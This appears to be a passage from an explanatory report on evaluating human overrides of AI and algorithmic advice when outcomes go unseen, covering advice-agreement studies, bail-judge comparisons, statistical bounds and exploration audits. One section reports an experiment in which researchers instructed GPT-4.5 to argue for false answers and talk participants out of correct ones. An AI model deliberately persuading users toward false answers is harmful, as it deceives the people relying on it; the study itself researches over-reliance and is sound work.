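| Shares the user's mistakes | 55 | 25 | 80% | 60% | 5 of 20 |
| Corrects the user's mistakes | 55 | 5 | 60% | 80% | 25 of 40 |

A user who ranked these AIs by agreement would put the one that shares their mistakes first, although it is only 60 percent accurate. That AI agrees slightly more often when the user is wrong (83 percent) than when the user is right (79 percent), so its agreement should make the user a little less confident. The AI that corrects the user's mistakes disagrees twice as often, in 40 cases, and a user who overrode it each time would be wrong in 25 of them.

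### Detecting quality in human advisers

Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas with computer-controlled advisers that had photographs and recorded human voices. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, judged which contained more, heard an adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. Half of the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was correct.

The first experiment had 46 participants, who each received advice from four advisers about 100 times per adviser. The advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. Advisers who were right 80 percent of the time had more influence than those who were right 60 percent of the time, with no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. In the group without feedback, the effect on influence was significant, and the effect on stated trust was in the same direction but just short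 of significance. So people could judge the quality of advice to some extent without seeing any correct answers.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Without feedback, participants' stated trust rose with how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Both affected their revised answers, but agreement had the larger effect. With feedback, accuracy had the stronger effect on trust, though participants still placed somewhat more trust in advisers who agreed more often than in equally accurate ones who agreed less.

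In the third experiment, three advisers had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, but one agreed with participants' correct answers more often when participants felt confident. Without feedback, participants trusted this adviser significantly more than one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence, but with feedback they trusted it least. Agreement is less useful to someone who is already sure, and participants seem to have noticed this only when they received feedback.

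People also use agreement to decide whom to ask for advice. In the nine experiments reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), 360 participants got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, participants picked the more agreeable adviser 61 percent of the time in a dot-counting task and 63 percent in a task about the dates of historical events. They picked the more accurate adviser 57 percent of the time in the dot task, but showed no reliable preference for accuracy in the dates task. Participants had little evidence for comparing advisers in the dates task, with only 15 practice questions per adviser and a difference of about 4 points in agreement.

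Without feedback, participants who had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one showed no overall preference, though individuals varied widely. When they received feedback, they chose the accurate adviser 83 percent of the time.

### AI assistants that are consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a text chat. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer even if it was false.

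The assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participant's original answer to the last question | Feedback? | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
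|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1, 123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2, 128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed assistants with a good record much more than those with a bad one, but without feedback the record made no significant difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent was not significant either, so it does not show that people preferred the assistant that had always been wrong. Experiment 3 randomly assigned its 420 participants to feedback or no feedback, so its results cannot be due to recruiting different people for the two conditions. About half received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Fewer people followed the hints, but again the assistant's record mattered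 only with feedback.

In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Participants had been 95 percent confident, on average, in the right one, so the percentage who accepted the assistant's answer shows how many people it talked out of a correct one. Feedback protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but not from a false answer given by one with a good record. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the assistant proved right four times accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38 percent of those who got no feedback on its answers.

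Participants without feedback noticed some signs of poor advice. In Experiment 2, when they disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations, the always-right version changed their minds 83 percent of the time and the always-wrong version 53 percent. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong version as mistaken more often. Yet they followed both versions equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

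Reliance was high from the start, and feedback about errors reduced it. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) similarly reported that human advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If users begin with high trust in an AI, not seeing outcomes mainly deprives them of reasons to lower that trust.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Participants agreed with the AI by the end of 83 percent of conversations, and with the humans by the end of 65 percent. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90 percent of people if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which do not differ significantly. Findings about human advisers may therefore not apply to AI even when people see every outcome.

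Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates, who had no financial incentive to be accurate and used the assistant for only one session. The no-feedback condition, which withheld every outcome, was also more extreme than most real settings, where overrides hide only some. A series of defaults on loans that the AI recommended could lower a loan officer's trust in it, much as feedback did in the experiments. The no-feedback condition is closest to the officer's experience with refused applicants. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Lu and Yin tested a condition where people see the results of approvals but not of refusals.

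### Why people detected quality in some studies and not others

Jones and colleagues had expected participants to notice poor advice without feedback, as people had in earlier studies of human advisers. One explanation they offer is that their design made agreement useless as a cue. In the first four conversations, the assistant agreed with the participant twice, whatever its accuracy, and two of the participant's original answers were right. When *a* is 0.5, the agreement formula gives 50 percent for every adviser. Participants could not use their confidence as a cue either, because they had felt sure of nearly all these answers, including the wrong ones.

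The type of advice may also matter. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to estimate the years of historical events, with advisers who each gave a year and a range around it. As Jones and colleagues point out, a wildly wrong year or a very wide range can expose a poor adviser even to someone who does not know the answer. A choice between two options reveals less, and a fluent AI can produce a plausible argument for the wrong one. The studies also differed in how much experience participants had with the advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw each adviser about 100 times, while Jones and colleagues' participants had only four conversations before the final one.

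When Lu and Yin varied agreement and held accuracy constant, reliance changed. Jones and colleagues did the reverse and found that, without feedback, reliance did not change. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results of both AI studies fit the idea that users who don't see outcomes respond to agreement rather than accuracy.

People can also misread agreement among AI outputs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who consulted a panel of AIs changed their answers to match the panel's more often when the AIs agreed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an AI that combined several types of input and showed users the prediction from each. The AI's final advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not these predictions agreed, but people followed it more when the predictions agreed. A lender that added a second AI trained on the same repayment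 records could make its officers more confident without giving them much new evidence.

### Which way the error goes

Users who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them tend to distrust one that disagrees for good reasons and trust one that shares their mistakes. They can make both errors with the same AI. In the example with 1,000 loan applications, the AI and the officers would have agreed about 598 applicants if their errors had been independent. They actually agreed about 800, partly because they were both wrong about 176 applicants, compared with the 75 expected from independent errors.

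Only 56 of those 176 shared mistakes came to light, as loans that ended in default. The other 120 were reliable borrowers whom both the AI and the officers turned down. An officer who judges the AI by how often it agrees with them counts those 120 cases in its favour, and counts the 119 reliable borrowers it recommended but the officers refused against it.

Users who feel sure of themselves are more likely to override the AI, which makes the problem worse. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants were less likely to adopt an AI's conflicting answer if they had felt more confident in their own. Jones and colleagues found the same in all four of their experiments, although 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately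 difficult, so experts doing familiar work may be better calibrated. But if a loan officer's confidence is misplaced, the refusals they feel surest about will most damage their opinion of the AI.

Users with no firm opinion are more likely to trust the AI too much. In Experiment 2, nearly nine in ten unsure participants adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

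Lu and Yin suggest designing models to agree with people as often as possible when those people are both confident and correct, so that they would still trust the model when it disagreed with them on other cases. To do this, developers would have to know when people are correct. For refused applicants, they would first have to estimate or collect the missing outcomes.

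## Estimating the missing outcomes from past decisions

Courts and lenders often have evidence about the kinds of people they refuse, because their judges or loan officers do not all refuse the same ones. If one loan officer turns down applicants whom another would accept, the second officer's records show whether such applicants tend to repay. Researchers have tested methods based on this idea mainly on bail, where the missing outcome is whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released.

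### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method for comparing human decisions with an algorithm's without estimating missing outcomes. The method requires decision-makers who differ in leniency but handle comparable cases.

Suppose a court assigns defendants at random to a lenient judge and a strict one, and each receives 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss it. An analyst uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. This leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released. If 11 of the 20 removed defendants missed court, 9 of the remaining 70 did.

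| | Released | Missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 | 30 |
| Lenient judge's cases after the algorithm removes 20 | 70 | 9 | 30 |

The analyst knows every outcome in this comparison because it only involves hypothetically jailing people whom a judge actually released. Compared with the lenient judge, the strict judge jailed 20 more people and had 8 fewer missed court dates. The algorithm would have prevented 11 missed court dates with the same number of extra detentions. If the strict judge's extra detentions came from overriding the algorithm's advice to release, those overrides were worse choices than the algorithm's own. A real comparison would need many more cases, since a difference of 3 missed court dates could easily be due to chance.

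Contraction cannot test the algorithm at a release rate above the lenient judge's 90 percent. It also tests the algorithm and the lenient judge together, because the judge had already jailed ten of the 100 defendants. Choosing from all 100, the algorithm alone might have released four of those ten and 66 of the people the judge released. If 8 of the 66 missed court, the algorithm would have had between 8 and 12 failures, depending on how many of the four would also have missed court. This range can widen as the lenient judge jails more people.

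The comparison fails if the caseloads differ. A strict judge who works night shifts and sees riskier defendants would look less skilled than they are.

### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. The researchers trained a model on released defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, and tested it on other cases. The judges had a recommendation from a simple six-item checklist but never saw the model's predictions. The study therefore compares their decisions with advice they could have had, but doesn't measure how well they overrode that advice.

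Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, although cases are not assigned by lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found no link between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of the defendants. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the table compares the stricter groups with it.

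| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates, judges' choices | Fall if the algorithm had chosen as many | Extra jailing the algorithm needed to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter groups | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

The second group could have drawn all its extra detentions from the 12 percent of defendants whom the algorithm ranked riskiest, but it drew only a third of them from there.

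This result might be due to the most lenient judges being unusually good at spotting risky defendants from signs missing in the data. In that case, the defendants they released would have been less risky than those with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the lenient group's cases and used it to predict outcomes for defendants released by the other groups. The predictions were close to the actual outcomes, so the lenient judges did not appear to have this special skill.

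It is harder to estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and those people's outcomes are missing. The researchers filled in these outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent at the same release rate, or jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

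These estimates assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features. The researchers therefore also tested the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient group would have missed court. The gains shrank to about 14 percent fewer missed court dates or 19 percent fewer people in jail. Some gains remained because most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the researchers knew those people's outcomes.

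The judges seem to have done worse partly because unrecorded factors made their decisions less accurate on average. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from recorded features alone, without data on who missed court. When this model chose the second group's extra detentions, missed court dates fell by 13.4 percent, instead of the 9.9 percent under the judges' own choices. If the judges had made good use of things only they could see, such as a defendant's demeanour, the model should have done worse than they did.

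### Overrides of a real risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who did see an algorithm's advice. The judges received a recommendation, along with scores from 1 to 6 for a defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. The study counts either event as misconduct.

One approach compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of people. This separates skill from leniency. If a judge releases more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks their risk the same way, the two rates will be the same. They differ only if the judge ranks people differently.

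To find the algorithm's rate, the researchers needed to know how low-scoring defendants would have behaved if judges had jailed none of them. They could estimate this in three steps because judges differed in strictness and received cases more or less at random.

1. They selected all defendants with a risk score at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants whom the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released.
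3. They fitted a line through the judges' figures and extended it to a judge who would release everyone in the group.

For example, suppose judges who release 70 percent of the group see a misconduct rate of 10 percent, those who release 80 percent see 11 percent, and those who release 90 percent see 12 percent. The line reaches 13 percent at full release, which is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate if it releases everyone at or below the cut-off. If the group makes up three-quarters of all defendants, the fair comparison is with a judge who releases three-quarters of all defendants. If that judge has a misconduct rate of 15 percent, their overrides added two percentage points. Repeating the steps with other cut-offs gives a comparison for judges with other release rates.

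Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. Random assignment was essential to this finding, because best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants alone would have allowed the share of underperforming judges to be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

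Judges who were good at overriding the algorithm used the recorded information in much the same way as those who were bad at it, and overrode the algorithm about equally often. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The better judges made more accurate decisions than a model built to imitate them, while the worse judges made less accurate decisions than the model imitating them. New York may therefore have a minority of judges with useful private information that the average result doesn't reveal.

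*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that underperforming judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These differences are only suggestive, but they are more useful to a court than the average effect of overriding.

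The main statistical risk is that the line may not continue as expected beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they used differently shaped lines, and when they extended the line only to the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest.

Other studies that compare strict and lenient judges often assume average monotonicity, roughly that each defendant has a better chance of release with judges who are more lenient overall. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* explains how judges who read the evidence differently can violate this condition. For example, if lenient judges tend to distrust one kind of defendant whom strict judges trust, the comparison may give the wrong answer for that kind. Angelova and colleagues do not need the usual form of the assumption, which would in effect require all judges to be equally skilled, but they do need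 the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge releases to vary with leniency in a regular way.

The same approach can reveal unequal treatment. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used it to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants in New York City, including those in jail. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

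### Showing the score in some cases and not others

In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. This let them measure exactly how the advice changed the number of mistakes, even though they could not count the mistakes.

The two judges in the contraction example show how this works. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court, or by jailing someone who would have returned. Let *J* be the number of people jailed, *F* the number released who miss court, and *q* the number who would miss court if the judge released everyone. Then *q* − *F* of the jailed people would have missed court, and the other *J* − (*q* − *F*) would have returned. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

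mistakes = *F* + *J* − (*q* − *F*) = *J* + 2*F* − *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it the same for both judges, apart from chance. The strict judge makes 30 + 24 − *q* = 54 − *q* mistakes and the lenient judge makes 10 + 40 − *q* = 50 − *q*, so the lenient judge makes four fewer. The unknown number also cancels out if one kind of mistake counts for more than the other.

The trial compares hearings with and without the recommendation, and cash bail takes the place of jail. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, had also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

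No hearings left the decision to the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how it would have compared with the judge. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the formula would have made significantly more mistakes about who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

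This result does not necessarily contradict the findings from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, because the comparisons differ. Kleinberg and Angelova compared people and algorithms at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County comparison uses the formula's own cut-off, which was much stricter than the judge's. Among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent and the judge demanded it in 25 percent. Most people return to court, so a stricter rule will usually make more mistakes when both kinds of mistake count equally, even if it ranks people well. The judge may therefore have been right to override the formula's cut-off. The 2020 analysis likewise suggested that the recommendations might be needlessly severe.

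A newer trial in Utah addresses unrecorded factors more directly. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the same risk assessment, but its researchers have all the information available to the judges, including the written statements police file to justify an arrest. They use generative AI to turn these texts into data they can adjust for. If the files contain everything that influenced the judges, it becomes more plausible to estimate a jailed defendant's outcome from similar defendants who went free. Few lenders or hospitals keep such complete records of what their staff saw.

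### Bounds that allow for unrecorded factors

Random assignment can make worst-case bounds much narrower. In the contraction example, the strict judge jailed 30 defendants. Based on that judge's records alone, the number who would have missed court if released could be anything from 0 to 30.

The lenient judge's records help because the two caseloads are comparable. The lenient judge saw 20 failures among 90 released defendants, and anywhere from none to all of the 10 detained defendants would also have failed, so the total for 100 defendants is between 20 and 30. The strict judge saw 12 failures, which leaves between 8 and 18 among the 30 people in jail. If the only aim was to prevent missed court dates, between 27 and 60 percent of the strict judge's detentions were justified. Extending a line through the two judges' failure rates, as Angelova and colleagues did with many judges, would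 give a single estimate of about 13 failures among those 30.

Without random assignment, an analyst can assume a limit on how much the refused cases differ from the approved ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications, officers refused 140 people whom the AI would have approved, and worst-case bounds put the share of officers' overrides that were right between 21 and 91 percent. Of the applicants whom both approved, 10 percent defaulted. If the 140 would have defaulted at one to three times that rate, then 14 to 42 of the refusals were right, and the officers were right in 28 to 42 percent of all their overrides. They would be right half the time only if the refused applicants were more than four times as likely to default as those whom both approved.

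This does not prove that the overrides were bad, but a manager who wants to defend the officers must argue that they can identify applicants with at least four times the usual risk. The limit is an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the repayment records.

Rambachan and colleagues developed a general framework of this kind. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the framework bounds an algorithm's performance under different restrictions on how people chose the visible cases. Liu and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm exists, meaning one that is at least as accurate for each of two groups, such as men and women, and no less fair. They call the set of algorithms that cannot be improved in this way the fairness-accuracy frontier.

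They show that an analyst can sometimes prove that an algorithm is not on this frontier without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender's algorithm advises against a certain kind of applicant, but officers accepted 80 of every 100 such applicants, and 70 of those 80 repaid. Whatever the other 20 would have done, at least 70 percent of these applicants are good borrowers, so recommending them all would be more accurate than rejecting them all. If such applicants are equally common among men and women, this change would also not affect the gap in approval rates.

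Liu and colleagues' result without restrictions applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar approval rates. The paper does not yet include an application to real data. In the lending example, all the evidence comes from cases where loan officers approved applicants the AI recommended rejecting, so this approach would be much less useful for a lender whose officers rarely do that.

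### Using outside facts such as prevalence

Outside data can sometimes show how common a condition is among untested people. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses records of 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51 percent had a mammogram over ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in about 3 percent of them. Published statistics suggested that about 2 percent of all the women would develop it.

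These figures almost determine the cancer rate among the untested women. Tested women with cancer make up 0.51 × 3 = 1.53 percent of the whole group. The rest of the 2 percent with cancer, or 0.47 percent of the group, must come from the 49 percent who had no test, so just under 1 percent of untested women would have cancer.

The researchers used a Bayesian model, which combines such outside knowledge with the data, to estimate which women were at risk. It gives each woman a risk score

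*r* = *X* · *β* + *Z*

where *X* contains her recorded features, *β* is the weight of each feature, and *Z* stands for everything unrecorded. Her chance of having cancer rises with *r*. Her chance of being tested depends on

*αr* + *X* · *δ*

where *α* measures how closely testing follows risk, and *δ* captures other influences on testing, such as a policy of inviting women over a certain age. The model must fit the observed tests and diagnoses as well as the known prevalence. It also assumes that some features, such as height, affect testing only through risk, so their *δ* is zero. Balachandar and colleagues call this the expertise constraint, because it relies on doctors and patients choosing tests mostly for sensible reasons.

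Some untested women came back for a later visit, which gave the researchers a partial check. Among these women, 4.1 percent of the fifth that the model rated at highest risk had received a cancer diagnosis by then, compared with 1.6 percent of the lowest-risk fifth. Without the prevalence figure, the model's estimates of cancer risk first rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. Young women seldom have mammograms, so those who do are unusually likely to have cancer, and the model generalized from them to all young women.

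Balachandar and colleagues also found that women at high genetic risk were tested less than their risk justified, perhaps because their doctors did not have the genetic results. To assess overrides, a hospital could use a similar model to estimate the risk of patients whom an AI flagged but a doctor chose not to test.

The estimate is sensitive to the published figure. If the true prevalence were 1.6 percent instead of 2 percent, only about 0.1 percent of untested women would have cancer, and if it were 2.4 percent, about 1.8 percent would. The published figure must also describe the same kind of people as the data. The method can allow for an approximate figure, but its answer is then less precise. The method is harder for lenders to use, because nobody publishes the share of a bank's applicants who would repay if it accepted them all.

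### Treating consistent refusals as correct

All methods that compare judges rely on cases about which people disagree, so they provide no direct evidence about cases that everyone refuses. To fill this gap, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 that analysts treat experts' refusals as correct when the experts are nearly unanimous.

They tested the idea on 83,311 reports to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and the recorded outcome is whether a child enters foster care within two years. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions, which are known for every report. If the model gave a report less than a 5 percent chance of investigation, they labelled it as a case where the child would not have entered foster care. They then trained the risk model on these labels and the real outcomes.

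The extra labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because staff's rejections were highly predictable for only a few reports. In a partly simulated version of the data with many confident and correct rejections, a model trained only on investigated cases made poor predictions for the rejected ones. The problem appeared only when the researchers included the rejected cases in the test.

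One person usually handles each report, so a predictable decision might reflect the habits of a single employee. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore measure how much each employee's past decisions influence a prediction. They count a decision as consistent only if the prediction is confident and does not depend on just one or a few employees.

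Even then, experts can all be wrong for the same reason. In the loan example, the AI and the officers both turned down 240 applicants, half of whom would have repaid. If an analyst treated all 240 refusals as correct and added them to the visible cases, the AI would appear to be right for 89 percent of these 860 applicants, when the true figure is 75 percent. A model trained on such labels would learn to turn down similar applicants, including those who would repay.

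The method is even less suitable for judging overrides. If officers consistently refuse a kind of applicant whom the AI recommends, the method counts all of those overrides as correct. The 2021 paper suggests checking whether the consistent decisions favour some demographic groups over others, but acknowledges that this check is not conclusive and that the data alone cannot show whether consistent experts are right. Consistent refusals are most useful when there is an independent reason to trust them, such as a law that makes some defendants ineligible for release.

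### Aims that the recorded outcome leaves out

All these methods evaluate a decision by one recorded outcome, but the decision-maker may have had other aims. A doctor may decline to order a biopsy because a frail patient does not want treatment. If the patient turns out to have cancer, the decision will look like a mistake in the records, although the doctor may have been right.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider, whereas in sentencing remorse and punishment also matter. They also checked whether judges might have been pursuing other goals. At the judges' release rate, their algorithm would have reduced missed court dates and cut arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90 percent of those in jail instead of 89, and the researchers could prevent even this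 small rise with almost no loss of accuracy. Angelova and colleagues' results were similar across several definitions of misconduct and across defendants of different races, ages and education levels. Neither study could rule out every other goal judges might have had. The New York data, for example, did not include defendants' jobs or families.

Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions to match the guidelines more closely. They would have had no reason to do so if their decisions had already been the best by their own standards. But judges may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist who studied bail in Kentucky, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40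 percent in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that judges face milder consequences for mistakes when they have followed a recommendation. If fear of a scandal leads a judge to jail someone against the judge's own estimate of the risk, court records do not show that motive.

Overrides that serve other aims can be better or worse than the advice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had not systematically departed from it. A study that measured only reoffending might count this leniency as an error. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

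Rambachan's method for studying individual judges can separate mistakes from preferences in some cases. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied it to the New York data. The method assumes that a judge weighs jail against missed court dates in their own way and may know things that are not in the data. It then checks whether such a judge could have made the recorded decisions while predicting accurately.

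Suppose a judge releases most defendants who have missed court several times before, and 40 percent of those released miss it again. The judge also jails some defendants with no such history, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25 percent of those jailed would have missed court. A judge with accurate predictions and a single risk threshold would release only people below the threshold and jail only those above it. So the released group could not be riskier on average than the jailed group, whatever private information the judge had.

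The conclusion depends on the judge having no reason besides risk to treat the two groups differently, so researchers must decide in advance which characteristics could affect a judge's preferences. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The estimate is a minimum because a judge can predict badly and still make decisions that some set of preferences would explain.

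## Collecting the missing outcomes

Any estimate of missing outcomes based only on past decisions rests on an assumption about the refused cases. A lender can replace much of that guesswork with evidence by lending to a few of the people its officers turned down and waiting to see who repays. Deliberately acting on some cases that would otherwise be refused, to learn their outcomes, is called exploration. Where exploration costs too much or would be wrong, an independent check or a later record can sometimes provide part of the missing information.

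### Approving some refused applicants at random

In the example with 1,000 loan applications, officers refused 140 people whom the AI had recommended. Suppose that after the officers have decided, the lender randomly selects 28 of the 140, or one in five, and lends to them on its usual terms. Since 119 of the 140 would repay, about 24 of the 28 should repay and about four should default.

The standard error of an 85 percent repayment rate in a sample of 28 is

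√(0.85 × 0.15 / 28) ≈ 0.067

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the repayment rate among all 140 is between 72 and 98 percent. That means between 2 and 28 percent of the refusals were right. Adding the 42 good loans that officers made against the AI's advice gives the officers a success rate of roughly 22 to 41 percent on all 200 overrides.

The officers see a success rate of 70 percent, but based on the repayment records alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 21 to 91 percent. The audit lowers the upper limit by 50 points and hardly changes the lower one. It also shows that the AI is more accurate than the officers, by between 4 and 11 points. Based on the records alone, the AI could have been anywhere from 11.6 points ahead to 16.4 points behind.

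The simple formula is rough for such a small sample, but Wilson's method, which is more accurate here, leads to the same conclusion. It gives a repayment rate of 69 to 94 percent if exactly 24 people repay, and an officers' success rate of 25 to 43 percent.

The price of the audit depends on how good the officers are, which the lender doesn't know beforehand.

| Of the 140, how many would repay | Expected result of 28 audited loans | Officers' success on all overrides (95% interval) |
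|---|---|---|
| 119 | 24 repay, 4 default | 22% to 41% |
| 56 | 11 repay, 17 default | 50% to 76% |

If the refusals were mostly mistakes, the audit is cheap and may even make money, because 24 repaid loans outweigh four defaults unless a default costs more than six times what a repaid loan earns. If the officers were mostly right, the lender has to absorb 17 defaults to find that out. It can limit its losses by starting with a handful of loans and stopping if many of them default, but the resulting interval will be wider.

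An audit of overrides doesn't cover the 240 applicants whom the AI and the officers both turned down. A second audit could lend to one in five of them, making 48 loans, of which about 24 would default. Together the two audits would narrow the range for the AI's overall accuracy from 52–90 percent to about 72–80 percent. But the second audit would cause six times as many defaults as the first, and it is harder to defend because both the officer and the AI rejected those loans.

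If officers can remove names they feel strongly about from the lottery, the remaining sample will probably contain too many good borrowers. Some exemptions may be justified, such as those based on evidence of fraud, but the outcomes of the exempted refusals stay unknown. Exempting 30 of the 140 would widen the range for the officers' success rate by 15 percentage points. The lottery can give applicants different chances of being drawn, as long as the lender records them. An applicant drawn with a probability of one in five then counts as five people, and one drawn with a probability of one in ten counts as ten.

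Officers may also behave differently once they know the lender will reverse some of their refusals. An officer who expects a second look might refuse doubtful applicants more freely, so the audit would cover a different set of refusals from the ones that prompted it.

### Apple tasting

A single audit measures past overrides, but a lender that keeps retraining its AI also has to decide how much to explore and for how long. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a simple form of this problem. A learning algorithm is given apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the algorithm learns whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

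Their solution starts from an algorithm designed for full feedback, in which every answer comes to light. Suppose that with full feedback it would taste at most *M*₊ bad apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, who returned to the problem, give the bound for the converted version. Over *T* apples, its expected number of mistakes is at most

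*M*₊ + 2√(*T* · *M*₋)

The second term counts the extra mistakes caused by missing feedback, and a short calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose the algorithm tastes a random share *q* of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then tastes at most *qT* extra bad apples on average. Each time it is wrong about a kind of good apple, an average of 1/*q* such apples go by before it tastes one and corrects itself, so it discards at most about *M*₋/*q* good apples. The sum *qT* + *M*₋/*q* is smallest when *q* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* · *M*₋).

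With 10,000 cases and *M*₋ = 4, the best share to explore is 2 percent, and the second term is 400 mistakes. With 40,000 cases, the best share falls to 1 percent and the second term rises to 800. The mistakes only double when the number of cases quadruples, because what the algorithm learns early on applies to more cases.

Some problems require more exploration than others. Raman and colleagues compare two cases that are equally easy with full feedback. If exactly one variety of apple is bad, an algorithm can taste everything until it meets the bad variety, and it makes only one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, an algorithm can't find out which one by discarding everything, so it has to keep tasting, and its mistakes grow with √*T*. A lender in a market where most people repay is closer to the first case, while a doctor looking for a rare disease is closer to the second.

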